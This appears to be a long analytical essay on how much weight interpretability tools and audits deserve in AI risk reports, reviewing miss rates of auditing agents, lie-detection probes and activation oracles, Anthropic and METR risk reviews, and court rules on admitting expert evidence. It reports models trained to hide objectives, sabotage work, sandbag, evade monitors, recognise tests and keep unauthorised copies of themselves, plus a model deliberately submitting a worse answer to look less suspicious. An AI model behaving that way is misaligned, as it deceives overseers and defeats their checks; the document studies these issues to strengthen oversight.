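In March 2025 Anthropic published an audit of a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper, which supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The biases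 ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. That is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the result covers only one planted problem. None of the teams was given a sound model, so they had no opportunity to raise a false alarm.

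People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to success. The researchers had also used this audit while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

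The contributions of interpretability and data search overlapped more than this suggests. The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents succeeded when it was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when its training data left those documents out. The tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search the documents.

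To avoid this problem, they repeated the audit with a natural language autoencoder trained on general text. In this tool, one language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Agents that had only this tool and a chat with the model could identify the hidden objective without seeing any of the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The website Noqta reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the natural language autoencoder and under 3% for the baselines.

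This is probably the clearest case of interpretability supplying something that conversation did not, and it matters most to an outside auditor who can read a model's activations but not its training data. But the agents failed at least 85% of the time, so a regulator should learn almost nothing when one of them finds no problem. The tool also didn't help agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were easy to find. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rule gave too little, and this makes comparisons with earlier audits harder.

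### Audits that relied on behaviour

Another agent that Anthropic built in 2025 holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours through conversation alone, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the 30% miss rate is for the agent and a careful human reader together. A third agent has the easier job of building a test for a behaviour that researchers specify in advance, rather than finding a problem nobody has described. It could tell models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

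Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, January 2026). The researchers trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two benign. An automated agent put each model through about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results.

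The auditor classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was sabotaging, and put the probability below 50% for each of the two benign models. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had also recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but they were among thousands of transcripts, and the auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring ones. He used no interpretability tools. The models sometimes stated their plan in their written reasoning, and the sabotage was also visible in their actions.

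Five models are too few to give useful error rates. An audit that misses half of all sabotaging models would still catch all three one time in eight. An audit that wrongly flags half of all sound models would still clear both one time in four.

A separate audit flagged all four models with realistic emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that develops when a model is trained on something narrower. The baseline models also raised concern. If they raised nearly as much concern as the misaligned models, flagging all four is weak evidence that the audit can distinguish misaligned models from baselines.

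### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared different sets of tools on the same models, which most of these audits do not do. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then received weaker or stronger training not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

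The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The three best tools were all behavioural. In the most successful tool, a second AI model writes many varied scraps of text, the model under investigation continues each one, and the agent reads the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

How much the interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but the text-continuation tool reached 86.6%. The interpretability tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. With the stronger training, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with interpretability tools than without them.

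A tool can hurt the agent's performance by producing false leads. Steering a model's activations towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the tool produced a useful clue but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, some models passed off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as real solutions. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools.

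A single case can easily overstate the value of interpretability tools if the comparison leaves out an effective behavioural method. In one version of the model with a planted scepticism towards laws regulating AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With a behavioural tool that supplies the opening words of the model's replies, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

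All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. The success rates are also generous, since an agent that gets one of its ten guesses right may have got the other nine wrong.

### Lie detectors on trained liars

Researchers know more about the error rates of deception probes because they can test a probe on thousands of honest and dishonest answers. *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports some of the most discouraging results. The institute's researchers trained 13 models with secrets, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English or assuming that the user was a woman. The models discussed the secret in their written reasoning but denied it when asked. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models about similar secrets they didn't have, so a denial was honest.

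Each detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest answers it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. The first probe in the table is the type whose threshold code needed correcting.

| Detector | What it reads | Score on lies told under instruction | Score on trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
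| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, higher than both probes. But the test favoured the judge because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

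Part of the drop probably comes from thresholds. The researchers had set the first probe's threshold using ordinary conversations, and it didn't suit these models. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it detected more than its near-chance score suggests.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested larger probes, trained on much more data, on seven of these model types and on the model that secretly promoted Bird Labs. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths. They argue that the maths model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. When the conversation included an example of it underperforming, its AUROC rose to 0.93.

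These results are much better, but reading activations may not be the reason. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This requires only the model's outputs, so anyone with access to those probabilities could do it. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. For hidden goals, then, the probe did no better on average than asking the model.

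Probes added more in the simulated sabotage tasks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap might have been narrower if the monitor had also seen the agent's written reasoning.

### Tools that answer in words

Thresholds also affect activation oracles, though a regulator may not notice because the oracles answer in sentences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle that had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, on a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though its AUROC was 0.83. Oracles of this type often answer "no" whatever the question, but the probability of "yes" still rises when the problem is present.

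The paper concludes that researchers should report AUROC, which is right if the aim is to measure what information an oracle can extract. But a regulator has to act on the oracle's answers, and until somebody corrected the threshold, this oracle would have given nearly every model a clean result without any sign of failure.

Performance also varies with the problem. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 on each of five tests. A second oracle, trained on different data, scored 0.95 instead of 0.81 on detecting reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score, but did worse on the other four tests. A regulator would learn little from an average over the five about the one problem that a developer claims to have ruled out.

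A different weakness of natural language autoencoders is that their descriptions contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that statements repeated at several points in the text were more often true. They could check this only for statements about the text the model was reading, because nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's thinking is true.

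*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the autoencoders' descriptions help a monitor tell true accounts from false ones. Across 40 conversations, the monitor preferred the true account to accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims in it, the monitor preferred the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The descriptions carried plenty of information about which activation they came from, but very little about whether a particular claim about it was true, which is what an accusation of lying would require.

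In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these tools could surface knowledge a model hadn't stated, tell when a hint had misled it, and catch a fabrication it hadn't admitted. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that improved the scores and reduced the number of false claims. A developer that reports an error rate for one of these tools should therefore say which version it tested.

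### Do the error rates carry over to real problems?

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, whereas a problem that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe could almost perfectly predict when a model with a planted trigger would write insecure code, but they left open whether planted problems are easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary significantly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether an advantage measured on them transfers to natural ones.

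Some published miss rates may be too high, because it is unclear whether models trained to lie actually believe the secrets they were trained to hide.

One test by Hollinsworth and colleagues used falsehoods that nobody had planted for an experiment. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This suggests probes can work on natural falsehoods. However, the researchers used only answers that an AI judge had rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful, and most of the difficult cases in a real audit would fall between those ratings.

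Most of the planted problems were also in fairly weak models. *Did you lie?* notes that Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for AuditBench and many other tests, ranks below a recent reasoning model with only 2 billion parameters. Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting lies told under instruction when the model was more capable. The researchers didn't test whether this holds for models trained to lie, and a more capable model might also be better at keeping its written reasoning uninformative.

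Few of these models were hard targets. The saboteurs in the January 2026 test were not trained to hide what they were doing, and *Did you lie?* did not train its models against the detectors. AuditBench provides some evidence on harder targets. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

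New methods may do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The researchers have not yet compared this method with other auditing methods, so it is unclear how much it would add.

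Even a well-measured error rate for single answers doesn't give a regulator an error rate for a whole model. A probe that flags 1% of honest answers will flag about 100 of the 10,000 that a perfectly honest model gives, so someone has to decide how many flags make a model suspect. In the saboteur test, the auditor had to make that kind of decision by judgement, because both benign models had produced some worrying transcripts. He decided correctly, but the test included only two benign models that he could have wrongly flagged.

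## How much weight do published risk reports give to interpretability?

The auditor in the saboteur test had to decide how many worrying transcripts made a model suspect. A developer writing a risk report makes the same kind of judgement on a larger scale when it combines audits, capability tests, monitoring data and sometimes interpretability findings into a single rating of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has published several of these reports since October 2025. It rated the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model as very low until August 2026, and then as low. Interpretability played no significant part in the first rating and a fairly small part in later ones. The ratings have depended far more on evidence that the models weren't capable enough to hide a dangerous goal from ordinary tests.

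### How a safety case turns evidence into confidence

Barrett and colleagues, who worked out how small doubts add up in a safety case about cyberattacks, used a method called Assurance 2.0. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed it for safety-critical systems in general. As in any safety case, the author breaks a top claim, such as "this model has no dangerous hidden goal", into narrower claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the narrower claims to the top one.

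Where claims rest directly on evidence, Assurance 2.0 separates a measurement from what it is supposed to mean. For example, "The probe flagged none of 5,000 conversations" is a claim about a measurement, which anyone with the logs can check. The safety case needs the further claim that the model told no knowing falsehoods in those conversations. Inferring the second claim from the first requires an argument about the probe's miss rate on this model, and most disputes about probes concern that step.

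The author also writes down the reasons for doubting each claim and argument, which the method calls defeaters. For example, the developer may have set the probe's threshold on a different model. Someone then investigates each doubt, which may turn out to be mistaken or may require the author to run another test or weaken the claim. If a doubt remains, the author leaves it in the safety case and explains why it is tolerable. Whoever judges the top claim can therefore see the objections next to the evidence, and has to decide whether any unresolved objection could plausibly reverse the decision.

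None of this quantifies confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried to do so by estimating a probability for each of the lowest-level claims. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. In their version, language models played all the experts. They found confidence hard to quantify, but the attempt can expose weak parts of a safety case and help a developer choose which doubts to investigate first.

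Anthropic uses phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of giving a figure. In its pilot report, it explained that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. In later reports, it also grades its reasons for thinking each route unlikely as strong, moderate or weak.

No grade applies to interpretability alone, so a reader has to infer its weight. One way is to remove the interpretability evidence and see whether the conclusion still holds. Appeals courts do something similar when a trial judge has wrongly admitted evidence. They uphold the verdict if the error was harmless, which means roughly that it probably didn't affect the result. Removing evidence in this way can underrate findings that overlap. If either of two findings would be enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, so each looks dispensable even though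 the conclusion needs one of them.

### A rating without interpretability

In its October 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not made significant use of interpretability tools or any others based on a model's internals. It still rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low, though not completely negligible.

The rating rested largely on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't dependably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Interpretability might have supported the claim about goals, but Anthropic relied on an audit with well over a dozen behavioural tests and techniques, and on hundreds of hours of human conversation with the model.

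Anthropic trusted the audit because Opus 4 was bad at keeping secrets. In one test, researchers gave it an ordinary task and a secret, harmful one. When it had space to reason in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Such a model would probably reveal its secrets at some point in a long audit, so there was less need to examine its internals.

Anthropic also said that if it had not already deployed models of similar design and size, it would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals to rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It expected interpretability to give firmer assurance in the future against models that intentionally undermine their evaluations.

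*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's questions revealed that Anthropic's training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from disclosing harmful information in its written reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this until METR asked. The training weakened the behavioural evidence, because the report relied a good deal on what the model wrote while reasoning. The model's activations might have provided a separate check.

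### What interpretability added for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, interpretability had a place in the argument. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company makes four main claims:

1. A model trained in Anthropic's usual way is relatively unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of its own.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
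3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in unwritten reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm despite Anthropic's safeguards.

Interpretability mainly supports the second claim, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and tests by outside organisations. Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many different situations, but did not think they were likely to catch one that was inactive in the situations they studied.

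These phrases roughly describe miss rates, so we can estimate how strong the evidence from the clean result was. Suppose "likely" means a 75% chance of catching a broadly active goal. A model with such a goal would get a clean result 25% of the time, and a model without one at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 4 to 1. If the chance of such a goal was 10% beforehand, the clean result lowers it to about 2.7% at best. For a goal that is active only in unusual situations, suppose the researchers had a 20% chance of catching it. The ratio is then at most 1.25 to 1, and a 10% chance falls only to about 8.2% at best.

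The percentages are invented, but other reasonable readings of Anthropic's wording give a similar contrast. The clean result is moderately useful evidence against one kind of problem and almost no evidence against the other, misalignment limited to particular contexts. Anthropic seems to agree, because it calls its case against this second kind "somewhat weaker" and relies more on its safeguards to address that risk.

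Interpretability also gives a little support to the first claim, on a point that behavioural tests can hardly address. A misaligned model might behave well for months after its release to avoid getting caught, so its good behaviour wouldn't show that it was aligned. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, mainly because it would expect to have seen some intermediate failure first, as a warning. It adds that the limited interpretability work on recent models is further reassurance. Good interpretability evidence may be most useful here, but the report uses interpretability only to supplement an argument from experience.

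Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported their case studies with independent methods. The finding doesn't make Opus 4.6 look safer and, if anything, is a reason to give the behavioural tests less weight, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

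Anthropic's conclusion would probably have stood without the interpretability work. Anthropic says that the risk from most routes to catastrophe depends on its expectations before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and its findings about what the model can do, and that a substantial change in any of these could raise the risk substantially. Interpretability is only one of several sources for the alignment findings. Anthropic also accepts that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to assess a model definitively by studying it in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is lying. It relies on converging evidence from the model's abilities, its training, its similarity to earlier models and the audits.

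The evidence about abilities seems to matter most. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a model would complete five such tasks in a row about once in 5,300 tries, if the attempts were independent. A model with a real hidden goal would have to complete such tasks far more often. Anthropic admits that the test is not strong evidence, partly because there are no human scores to compare it with. Further training might also have brought out more skill.

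METR (2026) reviewed the report using Anthropic's evidence and its own, which included a measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from unreleased tests. An outsider can check a model's abilities by giving it tasks, but checking an interpretability finding usually requires access to the model's activations. This makes it harder for a reviewer to give such a finding weight independently of the developer.

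### Steering as a check on behavioural tests

In the same report, Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. To investigate this with steering, researchers find a pattern in the activations associated with treating a situation as a test, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on believing it was being tested. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations it relied on for Opus 4.6 both with and without this kind of steering.

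The behavioural tests still provide the evidence of safety, and steering addresses a particular doubt about them. It does not require anyone to read a goal from the model's activations. In Assurance 2.0, the doubt would be a defeater and the steering result would be evidence against it.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether steering would have revealed a problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, suppressing awareness of tests modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

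The increase in misuse suggests that steering affected the model's behavior, but not necessarily by changing what the model believed about its situation. Anthropic's researchers have also made a model act more destructively by adding patterns associated with feeling peaceful, which have no obvious connection to tests. To rule out a similar side effect here, they would need to compare the result with that of suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength.

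The limited effect on deception is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive, or that steering failed to bring one out. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect such a tendency. To support the general technique, it cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a different style when it thought it was being tested. Steering made the model write as it would outside a test. But a coding style is very different from a dangerous goal, and nobody has shown that the technique works as well in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic also did not use steering in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers.

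Anthropic therefore relies mainly on data from its own staff's use of the model, since a model doing real work has no test to recognise. But ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than a good set of tests, so it may never produce the extreme situations in which a model would misbehave. For those situations, Anthropic relies on its audits and uses steering as a reason to trust them.

### What ruled out a hidden goal in Claude Mythos Preview

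Anthropic found no sign of an unknown dangerous tendency in Mythos Preview, and it considers three possible explanations. The model might not have one, it might have deliberately concealed one, or the assessment might never have created the conditions that bring one out.

Anthropic rejects the possibility of deliberate concealment mainly because Mythos Preview did not seem good enough at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. It cites real internal use as evidence that it did not miss the conditions that would reveal harmful behavior, since that use probably included opportunities for every kind of harm it was considering. The steering result matters less, as one of two reasons for thinking that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the findings. Without that result, Anthropic would know less about extreme situations, but it could probably still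 have "moderate confidence" in its overall conclusion.

It could hardly have reached that conclusion without the evidence about abilities, which was already weaker than it had been for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview sometimes completed secret side tasks undetected even while writing out long chains of reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had done. When researchers told it to attempt only tasks it was confident it could complete unnoticed, it tried just one and succeeded about 35% of the time. That result may have been chance, because the same instruction lowered its success rate in another test. In one transcript, the model deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious.

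Anthropic also found that a technical error had let the model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes a clean transcript less informative.

Anthropic's grades reflect its lower confidence. For Opus 4.6, it had counted the model's probable lack of harmful inclinations as a strong reason not to expect it to sabotage safety research through consistently poor work or poison the training data of future models. For Mythos Preview, it counted this as only a moderate reason. The grade for a third kind of sabotage, in which the model keeps unauthorised copies of itself running inside the company, fell from moderate to weak, but Anthropic gave a moderate grade to the narrower claim that the model would not use such copies to do harm. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview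 as very low but higher than for earlier models.

Better interpretability could have made up for some of this lost confidence. Anthropic suggests that, with perfect interpretability, one could measure how coherently misaligned a model is by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computations. In practice it has to judge from the inputs it tries, which can easily miss the relevant ones. Researchers had trained one model to write faulty code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and Anthropic's audit failed to detect it. Monitoring did catch that model's behaviour, but when a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring, it detected almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy.

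### A low rating from an inadequate report

Anthropic reorganised the argument for the next version, its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The report makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of which mentions interpretability. Interpretability evidence fits most naturally under the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment of a kind nobody knows about is very unlikely.

Anthropic divides this into four supporting claims. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and also unlikely based on the alignment assessment. It considers it only somewhat unlikely based on its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and likewise based on how these particular models were trained. None of the four claims is enough on its own to establish "very unlikely", so the main claim depends on how they combine, and they may not be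 independent. For example, if a more capable model were the first that could deceive its testers, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide and the alignment assessment would fail at the same time.

This main claim matters a lot because Anthropic is much less confident about what would happen if it were false. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may be more aware of tests, than it believes. A reliable method for reading a model's intentions would help with both problems.

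Anthropic also raised its rating from very low to low. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The findings from controlled assessments, including any from interpretability, had not been enough to keep the rating at very low.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

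METR's position is like that of an appeals court that upholds a judgment but rejects the trial judge's reasons. The same evidence can be enough to show that the risk is low but not enough to show that the model isn't misaligned, because a misaligned model that isn't capable of much harm poses little risk. A developer that reported only the risk rating would hide this difference.

METR's doubt that Anthropic would have detected a higher risk bears most directly on weight. If Anthropic would probably have made much the same findings about a more dangerous model, those findings have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly reassure anyone. METR's review suggests that interpretability had not given it and Anthropic a shared reason to believe the models were safe. The review doesn't measure how often the methods fail, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and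 described their review as relatively lightweight.

### What other developers rely on

Anthropic has published unusually detailed arguments about misalignment, so its use of interpretability may not be typical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assesses the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents running inside a company without its permission or knowledge.

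*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Mary Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) outlines a safety case based on behavioural tests of whether a model can get around oversight and whether it understands its own situation well enough to plan against its developers. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested reached a level that concerned them. Much the same argument supported Anthropic's early ratings, and it requires no claim about the model's goals.

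OpenAI has published findings on how well people and automated monitors can follow its models' written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning is an output, so this finding is not interpretability evidence, but how much monitors can learn from that reasoning affects how much a developer needs interpretability evidence.

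### One layer or a brain scan?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has hoped that interpretability will do much more than these reports use it for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he imagined a brain scan for AI models that would be very likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could use it to diagnose a model, correct the problem and scan again. His goal for Anthropic was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic partly because several teams had found a planted problem in an exercise, some with the help of interpretability tools.

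Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a more cautious view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published that May. He doubted that interpretability would become reliable enough to show that a highly capable model isn't deceptive. Existing tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, and researchers have no good way of knowing what they have missed, so a search that finds no deception can't show that there is none. He did not think behavioural methods could settle the matter either, because a capable model might behave well whenever it thought someone was watching. He recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several, so that one method might catch what another missed.

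The main question is whether anyone can establish a low miss rate. Amodei's scan would need one, because people would rely on its clean results. A layer in Nanda's sense can be useful even with a high miss rate, if it sometimes raises a justified alarm when nothing else does. The natural language autoencoders met this lower standard when they showed that Opus 4.6 had recognised tests without mentioning it. They are still far from the higher standard, because agents using them usually failed to find the objective Anthropic had planted.

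Amodei could fairly reply that the technology is young and that a poor miss rate today is weak evidence of how low it could get. Nanda could turn out to be too pessimistic if the tools improve. But researchers need agreed examples of strategic deception to measure a miss rate, and better tools won't automatically produce them.

Both companies' interpretability teams have since turned towards more immediate uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now works on problems that directly matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on them empirically.

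Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team once tried to understand models' mechanisms fully but now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This was well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

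The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A high miss rate matters less here than in a safety assessment, because they already know that something went wrong. If they find a possible cause with a tool, they can test it by changing the model's circumstances and checking whether its behaviour changes. If they find nothing, they can try another method without concluding that the model was innocent.

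Lindsey gives another reason for the new priorities that may matter more for future risk reports. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Weakness at this was part of Anthropic's case for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. As models lose that weakness, developers will need other evidence that a model isn't hiding a dangerous goal, and its activations are an obvious place to look. However much they need a clean result, the method's miss rate and likelihood ratio will stay the same until researchers improve it. Interpretability therefore shouldn't get more weight simply because the other evidence has become worse, though it will be tempting to give it more.

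## How should a regulator separate screening from weighing?

Courts separate admissibility from weight by giving the two decisions to different people. An AI regulator usually can't do that, because the same few specialists will examine a developer's probe, read its results and advise on whether to allow the release. The regulator can still make the decisions at different times, by approving a method for a stated purpose before anyone sees its results for the new model. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this with laboratory measures. Courts and agencies that both screen and weigh evidence mostly separate the two decisions less strictly.

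### Trials without a jury

The gas company UGI Sunbury won the right to run a pipeline under two properties in Pennsylvania, and a federal judge sitting without a jury had to decide how much the owners had lost. The owners' valuation expert, Don Shearer, relied on his "damaged goods theory", which he based partly on working in his grandfather's appliance shop and partly on studies of property prices after disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He supplied no data from those studies. He estimated that one property had lost 40% of its value and the other 60%. At an earlier hearing, he had described running through percentages in his head until he reached one he liked, and admitted that this sounded "kind of crazy".

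In *UGI Sunbury LLC v. A Permanent Easement for 1.7575 Acres* (2020), the company asked the trial judge to exclude the testimony of an expert, Shearer. The judge declined, partly because there was no jury, and set the losses at 15% and 30%. The Third Circuit threw out both awards. It held that Rule 702 protects any "trier of fact", so a judge sitting without a jury must also assess an opinion's reliability before weighing it. The judge may hear the testimony first, but must still rule on its reliability.

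The trial judge clearly gave Shearer's figures less than full weight, but he could not know how much less they deserved. The 40% he started from had no basis, so 5% would have been as defensible as 15%. A regulator who discounts a clean result from an untested probe likewise cannot know how large the discount should be.

Other courts are less strict. A federal trial court in Indiana, in *Hitachi Astemo Indiana, Inc v. XPO Logistics, LLC* (2022), explained that judges in its circuit need not apply *Daubert* before hearing the evidence in a trial without a jury, although they must decide admissibility at some point. *Duke v. Dunn* (2025) collects similar rulings. These courts usually reason that there is no jury to protect from questionable science. The Third Circuit was sceptical because most judges have no scientific training either, and it observed that even the less strict courts require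 relevance and reliability.

Judge Wynn wrote for the Fourth Circuit that trial judges in land-taking cases like UGI Sunbury's must first rule on admissibility, then consider all the admissible evidence together, and then make findings of fact and conclusions of law. An AI regulator could adopt this sequence without changing anything else about how it works.

### Agencies

US agencies have more freedom than courts to admit evidence. In formal hearings, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 556) lets them receive almost any evidence, provided they exclude what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The Act's reliability requirement applies to the evidence behind the decision rather than to each item as it comes in, because an agency's order must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence".

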